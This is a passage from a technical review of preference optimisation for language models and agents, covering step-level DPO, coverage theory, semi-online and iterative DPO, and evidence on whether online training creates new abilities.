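Each search pass requires running the task again, and the agent must be able to undo its actions to try an alternative. Putta and colleagues report that autonomous collection of the OpenTable data took one day. They warn that an agent may make many mistakes while searching, and that mistakes involving emails or payments may be hard to reverse.

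Putta and colleagues' theoretical result, like Hejna and colleagues' guarantee for labels that judge decisions, assumes that the labels follow the values of the best possible policy. *GPO* (2025) analyses a case closer to practice, in which the reference policy samples both actions and the labels reflect how well it would do after each one. DPO then has the same solution as maximising a weighted log-likelihood, in which each action's weight grows exponentially with its advantage under the reference policy. This solution has the same form as the optimal policy derived earlier for each state, but uses the reference policy's advantage instead of the best policy's. Training on such labels improves the reference policy but does not generally reach the best one. An action that helps only if the agent also handles later steps better gets no credit until an improved agent collects new data.

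### Locating the first error

If someone can identify where an attempt went wrong, the developer does not need to test every decision. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to mathematics. The model writes solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers keep those with a wrong final answer. A person or GPT-4 finds the first incorrect step in each. The model then writes new continuations from the correct steps before it, and the researchers keep those that reach the right answer. The first step of such a continuation becomes the chosen output, and the incorrect step becomes the rejected one.

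In one example from the Step-DPO paper, a model has to find the smallest positive number that satisfies a remainder condition. Its first three steps correctly reduced the problem to −2,505, but in the fourth it added 2,520 and got 30 instead of 15. DPO on the whole solution would have discouraged all four steps, while Step-DPO discourages only the fourth.

With about 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO improved six fine-tuned models by 1.0 to 3.0 points on the MATH test, with the largest gain on a 72-billion-parameter model. Lai and colleagues also found that the model's own corrections worked better than corrections by people or GPT-4, which the model was unlikely to produce. *GPO* gives separate support for concentrating on important steps. Its version of DPO scored 1 to 7 points higher than ordinary DPO on all seven reported measures.

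*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) criticises Step-DPO for ignoring every step except the first error and relying heavily on people or GPT-4 to find it. *Full-Step-DPO* instead trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and uses all the scores in the loss. *CPL* (2024) accepts that labelling first errors may give more accurate preferences, but argues that it explores too few of the possible lines of reasoning. Its loss adds an estimate of each step's advantage, so that pairs with a large difference in advantage count for more.

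Labelling each step automatically takes many samples. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a step counts as correct if it is consistent with the right final answer across at least eight completions sampled from that point. A ten-step solution would therefore need at least 80 completions. In mathematics these are only text, but for an agent each would be another run in the environment.

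Researchers have applied the same idea to agents, where a proposed correction has to work in practice. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a method that changes individual steps of a failed attempt to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a correction it has validated.

### Segments and matched steps

A developer can also compare segments of several turns, as Hejna and colleagues did with 64-step clips of robot movement. If the failed flight attempt were split into two-step segments and a rater correctly rejected the one containing steps 5 and 6, training would discourage the sound step 5 along with the mistake at step 6. Labelling the whole attempt discourages all five sound steps before the mistake.

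*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* combines comparisons of whole trajectories with comparisons of individual steps. The current policy attempts each task four times, and the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts form an ordinary trajectory pair. The score depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, with small deductions for tool calls and extra steps. A program then matches steps across the two attempts, in order, by comparing their actions, tools and stored notes. Each matched pair of steps adds its own DPO term.

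Adding the matched steps raised accuracy from 61.6% to 76.0% on Bamboogle, a set of search questions, and from 21.3% to 36.2% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Giving more weight to pairs that were difficult for the model raised these scores to 81.6% and 41.7%.

The large gains may arise because each matched pair has its own weight in the gradient. In the trajectory-level loss, all steps share one weight, and learning slows for all of them once the total margin is wide. Finer credit assignment is not a convincing explanation, because the label on each matched step still comes from the outcome of the whole attempt. A sound step in a failed attempt is therefore still treated as rejected. The matched states also differ, so their normalising constants do not generally cancel.

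### Coarse credit or costly labels

The table compares what each method needs before it can update the policy.

| Method | Unit compared | Runs per task | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Whole attempts | 1 in each round | An expert trajectory |
| *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* | Whole attempts and matched steps | 4 each time | A judge of final answers |
| Debate training | Speeches | 8 transcripts per question in each round | A judge that states its confidence |
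| Davinci-Tool | Single turns | Up to 21 | Restorable states and a verifier |
| Agent Q | Single actions | 1 in each search pass | A way to undo actions and a ranking model |
| Step-DPO | Reasoning steps | 1 failed solution and several continuations | Someone to find the first error |

The runs differ in length because a branch that starts from a saved state repeats only the later part of the task. The count for Davinci-Tool also excludes the runs that produced its 30,395 demonstrations. Calling the training stage offline therefore gives little indication of how much interaction a method needs overall.

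Longer tasks make both problems worse. The earlier calculation assumed ten steps with a 10% chance of a mistake at each, and a sound first step received a net push of 15 for every 100 whole-attempt pairs. With 50 steps and a 2% chance of a mistake at each, the overall success rate is almost the same, but the net push falls to about 3. The average failed attempt contains 48 sound steps, and training discourages all of them.

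Testing every decision makes the number of turns grow even faster. Two extra branches at each step of a ten-step task bring the total to 120 turns, including the original attempt. For a 50-step task the total is 2,600, because there are five times as many decisions and each branch runs about five times as long. Limiting the number of forks to ten, as Yuan and colleagues did, would avoid most of those turns but leave 40 of the 50 decisions without a direct comparison.

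## Why a fixed dataset limits exploration

However a developer turns trajectories into pairs, an offline dataset stops growing before training starts. This restricts DPO in three ways:

- If nobody sampled a good output, no pair can mark it as chosen.
- If an output appears in no pair, the loss does not directly control its probability, which can rise through likelihood displacement.
- On tasks with many turns, the trained policy can reach states that occur in no stored trajectory, where it has had no feedback.

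### Outputs that nobody sampled

Suppose an agent has to find a record in a database and then convert its date to another format. The model does each step correctly in 1 of 30 samples, independently of the other, so it does both in 1 of 900. A dataset with eight samples of the task therefore has only about a 0.9% chance of containing a complete success. Without one, a checker that tests only the final result fails all eight samples, and the developer has no preference pair to train on.

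Now suppose that training is online and the reward gives partial credit for each skill. About 24% of groups of eight contain at least one sample that finds the record, so training can soon start reinforcing that skill. Once the policy finds the record in 90% of samples, both skills appear together in 3% of samples, and about 22% of new groups of eight contain a complete success.

This gain requires both new samples and partial credit. With partial-credit labels, DPO can strengthen each skill from stored pairs, but none of the original eight samples combines the two. With new samples but no partial credit, online training also stalls, because every sample scores zero in 99.1% of groups and GRPO gets no learning signal from them. On average, the developer needs about 113 groups to see one success.

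*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on one problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Online training that rewarded only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. A copy of the model first trained to avoid the correct solution never solved the problem under either reward, although partial credit taught it some of the intermediate steps.

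Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that is vanishingly unlikely under the base model. Their mathematics result supports a weaker claim. A rate of 3.9% means 5 successes in 128 attempts, which is rare but not vanishingly so. The copy that started at zero also finished at zero. They also trained and tested on the same problem, with partial credit designed around its solution.

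A fixed dataset can avoid the discovery problem if it includes successes from a stronger model or a person, as described earlier.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to compare what offline and online preference training can guarantee. They assume that the reference policy wrote the stored outputs, and measure how well it covers another policy $\pi$ by the largest value of

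$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over all prompts and outputs. If $\pi$ gives an output half the time and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 samples, the ratio is 5,000.

Global coverage means that one constant, $C_{\text{glo}}$, bounds the ratio of a policy's probability for an output to the reference policy's, for every policy and output. Since a policy may put all its probability on any one output, the reference policy must give every output a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local coverage requires a bound, $C_\kappa$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\kappa$.

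Let $J$ be the usual KL-penalised objective, and let $\delta$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on outputs from the reference policy. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_\kappa\sqrt{\delta}\big)$$

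where $\kappa=2R'/\beta$ and $R'$ is the largest absolute value that the reward model can return. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good for the same reward error. They also prove that without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee at all.

### A policy with a perfect loss and an infinite penalty

The proof uses a case with three outputs. For illustration, suppose the reference policy produces the first two equally often and never produces the third. The true rewards of the first two are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 2.

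If a policy's learned rewards for the first two outputs are both 0.2 too low, then by the formula for the optimal policy, each of their probabilities is multiplied by $e^{-0.2/2}$, or 0.905. Their combined probability is therefore 90.5%, and the third output gets the remaining 9.5%.

| | Reference | Optimal policy | Policy with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 50% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| Second output | 50% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
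| Third output | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Difference in implicit reward, first minus second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.03 | Infinite |

The error is the same for both labelled outputs, so it cancels from their difference. The faulty policy therefore predicts every preference as well as the optimal policy does and has the same DPO loss. But it sometimes produces a third output that the reference policy never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective minus infinity. Labelling more samples from the reference policy would not help, because none would include the third output. In the earlier three-output example of likelihood displacement, more samples from the reference policy would have included the unlabelled output.

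A reward model trained on the same pairs has no information about the third output either. But RLHF measures the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, so the penalty rises once the policy starts to produce that output. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the exact RLHF solution has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy. Developers can enforce this bound on the scores by clipping or normalising them. Without it, the third output's score could be high enough to outweigh the penalty, and RLHF could fail as well.

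### How far the theorem applies to real models

For real language models, the penalty is finite. If the reference policy produced the third output once in a million samples, the faulty policy's KL divergence would be about 1.03. With $\beta$ at 2, the penalty would be 2.06, compared with 0.06 for the optimal policy. The third output's implicit reward would be about 23, which is far too high for any ordinary reward. But this would add only about 0.0005 to the average squared error, because the reference policy rarely produces that output.

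Global coverage therefore holds for real models, but with constants so large that the bound on DPO's error has no practical value. For example, an output of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a total probability of $10^{-300}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{300}$. The local constant $C_\kappa$ can also be enormous. Song and colleagues note that a modest KL divergence still permits an exponentially large ratio on a single output, so they have to assume that $C_\kappa$ is reasonably small.

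The negative result also describes a worst case. A bad policy can fit the preferences perfectly, but training will not necessarily produce one. The result for RLHF assumes that online optimisation reaches the exact solution, which PPO does not guarantee.

Generalisation between outputs can make DPO safer than the worst case suggests. In one simulation, Song and colleagues represented 100 responses with 16 shared features and trained on pairs from only the first 50. Both DPO and online training made the best response more likely, even though it was not among those 50. In another simulation, the responses had no shared features, so comparing two of them gave no information about the rest. DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data, regardless of their quality. Language models do generalise between similar answers, but not always in the intended direction, as the experiments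 on likelihood displacement showed.

Developers usually limit how much probability shifts towards unseen responses by training for only a few passes through the data, as Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) note in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*.

Song and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, HyPO, which trains on stored pairs but measures the KL penalty on fresh outputs:

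$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The fresh outputs are unlabelled, so they can be used to measure how far the policy has moved but not how good its outputs are. Using them on Reddit summaries raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, although results varied by more than 2 points between runs.

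HyPO still scored below published PPO results, so controlling drift explains at most part of the advantage of online training. HyPO is also much slower than DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one pass through the data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO on the same kind of machine.

### States that only the new policy reaches

An unfamiliar action also changes what an agent sees next. Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether a policy reaches useful states from whether it takes useful actions once there. A stored preference pair can improve an action in a recorded state, but if the new action leads to a state outside the data, the dataset has no pairs to correct the actions that follow.

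Suppose the stored trajectories show an agent looking up a customer by email address. After training, the agent sometimes searches by surname and gets a list of twelve people. No stored trajectory contains such a list, so no preference pair compares asking the customer for a postcode with picking the first name. If the agent picks the wrong person, every later page also differs from those in the data.

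These departures accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of leaving the familiar states at each turn and never returns. It makes on average 0.9 decisions in unfamiliar states in a ten-turn task, and about 18 in a 50-turn task. The task is five times as long, but the number of decisions without relevant data is about 21 times as large.

As a model improves, it can also reach situations that the dataset barely covers. If only 10 of 200 stored attempts get past a login page, the dataset contains at most 10 examples of what happens afterwards. DPO may use the other attempts to correct the login failures. Nearly every new attempt then reaches pages for which the dataset has very few examples.

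A developer can add trajectories with mistakes and successful recoveries to the dataset, but only for mistakes that someone anticipated or an earlier agent made. A KL penalty on fresh trajectories can discourage the agent from acting very differently from the reference policy in a new state, but someone still has to run or judge the reference policy's action to find out whether it would work there.

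### Reweighting existing behaviour

These limits matter less when preference training only has to reweight behaviour that the model already shows. Suppose a model declines harmful requests politely in 40% of samples and curtly in 60%. Eight samples contain both kinds about 98% of the time, so stored pairs can teach the preference without further search. Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with length rewards, described earlier, fit this account.

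Replacing a fixed dataset with samples from the current policy does not add deliberate exploration. The policy mostly produces outputs to which it already assigns high probability, and its samples usually become less varied as training concentrates its probabilities. Deliberate exploration changes the objective to favour outputs that the sampling policy seldom produces, as *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does.

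Sampling from the current policy can still improve coverage over time, even without an exploration bonus. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of DPO that draws and labels a new batch of outputs from each updated policy. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy moves closer to the target and samples more relevant outputs. This makes the next batch more informative, and the process repeats.

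To reach a target error $\varepsilon$, this method needs a number of labels proportional to $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ is a related measure of coverage. In the worst case, any method restricted to outputs from the initial policy needs a number proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$. The table uses $C = 1{,}000$ and ignores all other constants.

| Target error | Labels, initial policy only | Labels, redrawn batches |
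|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 4,600 |

The analysis assumes a simple class of policies, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Even under these assumptions, each batch must contain roughly $C$ labels before the cycle can begin. Redrawing samples speeds up learning once the first batch contains useful comparisons, but finding those comparisons still requires the initial labels. If another model generated the stored outputs, that model's coverage determines the offline limit instead.

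### Whether online training finds new abilities

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether online training with checkable rewards takes models beyond what their base models could already sample. Much of the evidence uses pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while pass@$k$ at large $k$ roughly indicates how many of the problems it can solve at all.

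Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the average pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of crossover for six reinforcement learning algorithms. They found that the trained models' reasoning paths were already in the base models' sampling distributions, but that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, introduced new reasoning patterns. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), the base models overtook the trained ones at tens to hundreds of attempts. Sampling the trained models more randomly narrowed the gap but did not close it.

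A small later test in *What Broke & Why* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Online training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems when given 64 attempts at each problem. The test had only 30 problems, so a single problem changes pass@64 by 3.3 points, although the report calls the answer decisive.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that online training does create new abilities. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. They defined a problem as solvable if the success rate was at least 12.5%. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable.

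They explain this by extending the two-skill example. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. Raising each step to 70% raises the overall rate to 16.8%. Training on short problems can therefore make a long one solvable, even if the model never earned a reward on it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model with a success rate of 0.24% fails all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000. If training then raises its success rate to 16.8%, the model has gained an ability by Wang and colleagues' definition, while by a stricter definition it has only gone from succeeding rarely to succeeding often. The choice of definition hardly matters to a user who will make five attempts.

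Experiments on combining skills give clearer evidence of when training works. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits and adding 3 to the first digit. All the models in the table performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Some had also seen 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Qu then gave each model the same online GRPO training and tested it on new combinations.

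| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before and after GRPO | Pass@64 before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before GRPO began, so its ability was not created from nothing, even though the result looks that way. A few rare rewards were apparently enough for it to learn from. The pass@64 of the Qwen model with 100 combined examples rose by 30 points, which also contradicts the view that online training only sharpens existing abilities.

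Results also vary across other studies of combined skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that online training helped models progress from two-part problems to longer chains, but only if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well but rarely combined them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on the combined tasks because this also improves the individual skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora saw more generalisation on a number puzzle, where trained models solved larger problems and used solution structures absent from training.

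The length of training and the order of problems also matter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites long training runs in which the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems, unlike standard training, can take models beyond what the base model can solve.

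The evidence suggests that online training can make previously unsolved problems solvable if it starts from occasional successes, partial credit or easier problems that share the same steps. Without any of these, new samples add little, and training on stored examples may work better. In Qu's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B remained at zero after 150 GRPO updates, while training on 300 worked examples raised it to 75.1% before any online training.

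## Drawing new samples during training

A developer can draw new samples less often than at every update. The number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model, $s$, ranges from 1 in online training to infinity in offline training. Changing $s$ affects only the age of the samples, so the DPO loss stays the same.

### Iterative DPO and the choice of reference policy

Iterative DPO lies towards the offline end. In the form that Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) describe in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, the developer first trains a separate preference model on the stored pairs. Each round then has three steps:

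1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a new set.
2. The preference model picks the best and the worst answer to each prompt, which become a pair.
3. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

Semi-online DPO uses the same loop with much shorter rounds, sometimes only five updates long. A person, a stronger model or a program that checks answers can replace the preference model.

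At each refresh, the developer also has to decide whether the reference policy moves. If it stays fixed, every round aims at the same optimum. If the newly trained policy becomes the reference, the next round multiplies each output's probability by the reward factor again. After $n$ rounds of exact training with the same reward, the result is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

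which is what a single round would give with $\beta$ divided by $n$. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0 and a $\beta$ of 2, the better answer reaches 62% after one round, 73% after two and 88% after four. A fixed reference would hold it at 62%. With a moving reference, $\beta$ therefore controls how fast the policy drifts but no longer limits how far. Xiong and colleagues got better results on mathematics with a moving reference, where a checker supplied the reward.

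### From offline to online with one loss

Lanchantin and colleagues tested several values of $s$, always starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics they used problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
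|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the possible gain on Math500, and refreshing the samples once every 100 updates was enough to get the rest. The differences among the last four rows mean little, because the standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points and come from repeatedly sampling one trained model, not from repeated training runs.

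For instruction-following, the prompts were 1,000 requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed the preference pair. The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests, each with two judge models.

| Training | $s$ | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
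|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The headings in the published table appear to be in the wrong order, so the order here follows another table in the same paper that repeats some of the scores.

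Offline DPO trails online DPO by much more on these tasks, by 12 to 30 points. GRPO scores lower than online DPO in three columns and higher in the fourth, so the results do not clearly favour either algorithm.

In the mathematics runs, the reference policy changed with the sampling model in semi-online and online DPO but stayed fixed in offline DPO. Some of the gap between offline DPO and the other two could therefore arise because their models were freer to drift from the starting model. This cannot be the whole cause, because the gap was larger in the instruction-following runs, where the reference policy always stayed fixed.

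The close match between online DPO and GRPO in mathematics has a simple explanation in the gradients. If the reference moves at every update, it is identical to the policy when the update begins. Both implicit rewards are then zero, and every pair gets the same weight of 0.5. The update pushes one correct answer up and one incorrect answer down with equal force. GRPO in this study subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If a fraction $p$ of $N$ answers is correct, its pushes add up to

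$$N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_c-\bar g_r\big)$$

where $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_r$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the incorrect answers. DPO with a randomly chosen pair gives $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\bar g_c-\bar g_r)$ on average. Apart from GRPO's small KL term, the two methods push in the same direction on each problem and differ only in how they weight problems against one another. With eight answers, GRPO gives a problem with four correct answers a weight of 2 and a problem with one correct answer a weight of 0.875, while DPO weights them equally.

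Two other tests are consistent with this explanation. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one did not substantially change the results, nor did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss.

Online training on maths did not carry over to following instructions, or the reverse. Training on instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. The table shows the results when Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both, with GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.

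| Online DPO on | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Instructions only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| Instructions, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then instructions | 33.3 | 78.8 |

When training on instructions came last, it erased the whole gain in mathematics as the policy adapted to the reward model. Including a checker in the training mix prevented this.

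In semi-online training, the sampling model does not change within an interval, so other machines can generate all the answers for the next $s$ updates in parallel, without waiting for the trainer. This saves more time when $s$ is larger and when each rollout takes longer, which is why the researchers suggest the method for agents.

### Instability returns with the new samples

Semi-online and online DPO give up the stability of fixed data. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged suddenly.

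Their main remedy was to change a setting in Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides a parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, a parameter with steady gradients of about $10^{-6}$ moves almost as far as one with gradients of 0.01. When the loss is nearly flat, the optimiser keeps taking full-sized steps in directions that are mostly noise. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, as the researchers did for mathematics, cuts the step for gradients of about $10^{-6}$ to about 1% of its previous size. This slows learning, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

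The longest interval that works also depends on the task. An interval of 100 updates gave good results in mathematics but was too unstable for instruction-following. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, one pass through the prompts takes about 32 updates, so the model would go through them about three times before the first refresh.

In some mathematics runs, the answers became very short and the reward on held-out problems fell. This length collapse was more likely with a fixed reference policy and with faster training. Early in training, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the preference pairs favoured short answers, and in unstable runs the answers became extremely short. Updating the reference policy along with the sampling model prevented the collapse. This is surprising because a fixed reference is supposed to keep the policy close to its starting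 point. In the instruction-following runs, the answers grew longer instead, because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. For those runs, the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward.

The researchers found no reliable remedy for entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In mathematics, it fell sharply in every semi-online and online run, with both DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no fall, but the researchers measured entropy on the training answers, which the offline policy had not written, so they may have missed one. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not keep entropy steady at any strength they tried. A policy with low entropy keeps producing much the same answers, so new samples add little to exploration.

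Likelihood displacement was less of a problem in these runs. The chosen answers lost little probability, and adding an SFT term, the usual remedy, did not help.

### Why new samples help when the preferences are the same

In the experiments above, the checker or reward model scored every new sample, so the online runs received more feedback than the offline ones, which easily explains their advantage. The advantage is much harder to explain when the reward model was trained on the same pairs as offline DPO, because the new samples then add no human judgements.

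Coverage may explain why online training does better, since an online run trains on far more outputs, including better ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judge and relabelled four public preference datasets. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used a smaller preference model fitted to them. Both used the IPO loss and 770-million-parameter policies. Online training gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tuned only the offline runs.

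In a further experiment, every pair from an online run was saved. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, while training on them in random order keeps the same coverage and changes only when the model sees each pair. On three of the four datasets, the shuffled data did barely better than the original offline data, so coverage alone does not explain the gap between offline and online training. On the fourth, which consisted of chatbot conversations, the shuffled data came close to online training.

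Timing can matter because a pair from late in the run compares two answers that the starting model would rarely write. If shuffling moves this pair to the beginning, the pair does little to correct the mistakes the model makes then. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the later success of semi-online training.

The quality of the stored answers did not explain the gap between offline and online training either. When both answers in every pair came from a strong policy that had finished online training, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better.

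The conclusion about coverage depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained policies simply to imitate the better answer in each pair, shuffled online data matched online training. Larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three datasets. Part of the problem with shuffled pairs may therefore come from how contrastive losses such as IPO and DPO use pairs that are far from the current policy.

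The theory of Kim and colleagues, in which each batch improves the coverage of the next, seems to conflict with these results, but its assumptions differ. It assumes that a judge with the true preferences labels every new batch, so it describes online training that receives new information. It also assumes that each update exactly minimises the loss within a simple class of policies. The order of the pairs should then matter little, because the shuffled set includes all the informative late pairs. Shuffling hurts in practice, which suggests that real training falls well short of exact minimisation.

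Zhang and colleagues compared a preference model with the implicit reward of an offline DPO policy as ways of judging answers. They trained both models from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, with the same optimiser settings. The preference model came closer to the true preference probabilities and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

A test with randomly flipped labels suggests why. The DPO policy could memorise the labels, while the preference model stayed at chance. The preference model adds a single layer that reduces an answer to one number, whereas DPO's implicit reward sums a log-ratio for every token over the whole vocabulary, which gives it far more ways to fit noise.

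Their method, DP3O, passes the preference model's knowledge to the policy without any new samples. It replaces the certain label on each stored pair with a target probability

$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference model's estimate and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. If the estimate is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.7. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin.

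The table gives win rates for Pythia-2.8B, averaged over comparisons with the base model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset. In the noisy conditions, the researchers flipped 30% or 45% of the labels.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

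Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with clean labels it closes only about half of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the new samples. Even with a preference model, the first round of iterative DPO scored 41.2, well below offline DPO, though it used only a third of the prompts.

Relying on a learned preference model to rank new samples is risky when the labels are noisy. New samples helped only while the model ranked them well. With 45% of labels flipped, the model was so poor that each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse.

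Swamy and colleagues attributed their results with Reddit summaries to good outputs being easier to recognise than to write, which would also account for the judge's advantage. The table lists what the three comparisons controlled for.

| Study | Held equal | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Loss, starting model and the full set of online pairs | Order of the pairs | Random order lost most of the online advantage on three of four datasets |
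| Zhang and colleagues | Stored pairs, starting model and optimiser settings | Certain labels or a preference model's probabilities | Probabilities closed about half of the gap |
| Swamy and colleagues | Original human preferences, starting model, loss and settings | Stored summaries or new ones ranked by a reward model | New summaries did clearly better |

These explanations can be combined. Judging outputs is simpler than generating them, so a separate reward model can learn more from limited comparisons than the policy's implicit reward does. Using that model to label stored outputs improves the policy somewhat, but using it to label the policy's current outputs helps more. Those labels are most useful while the samples are recent.

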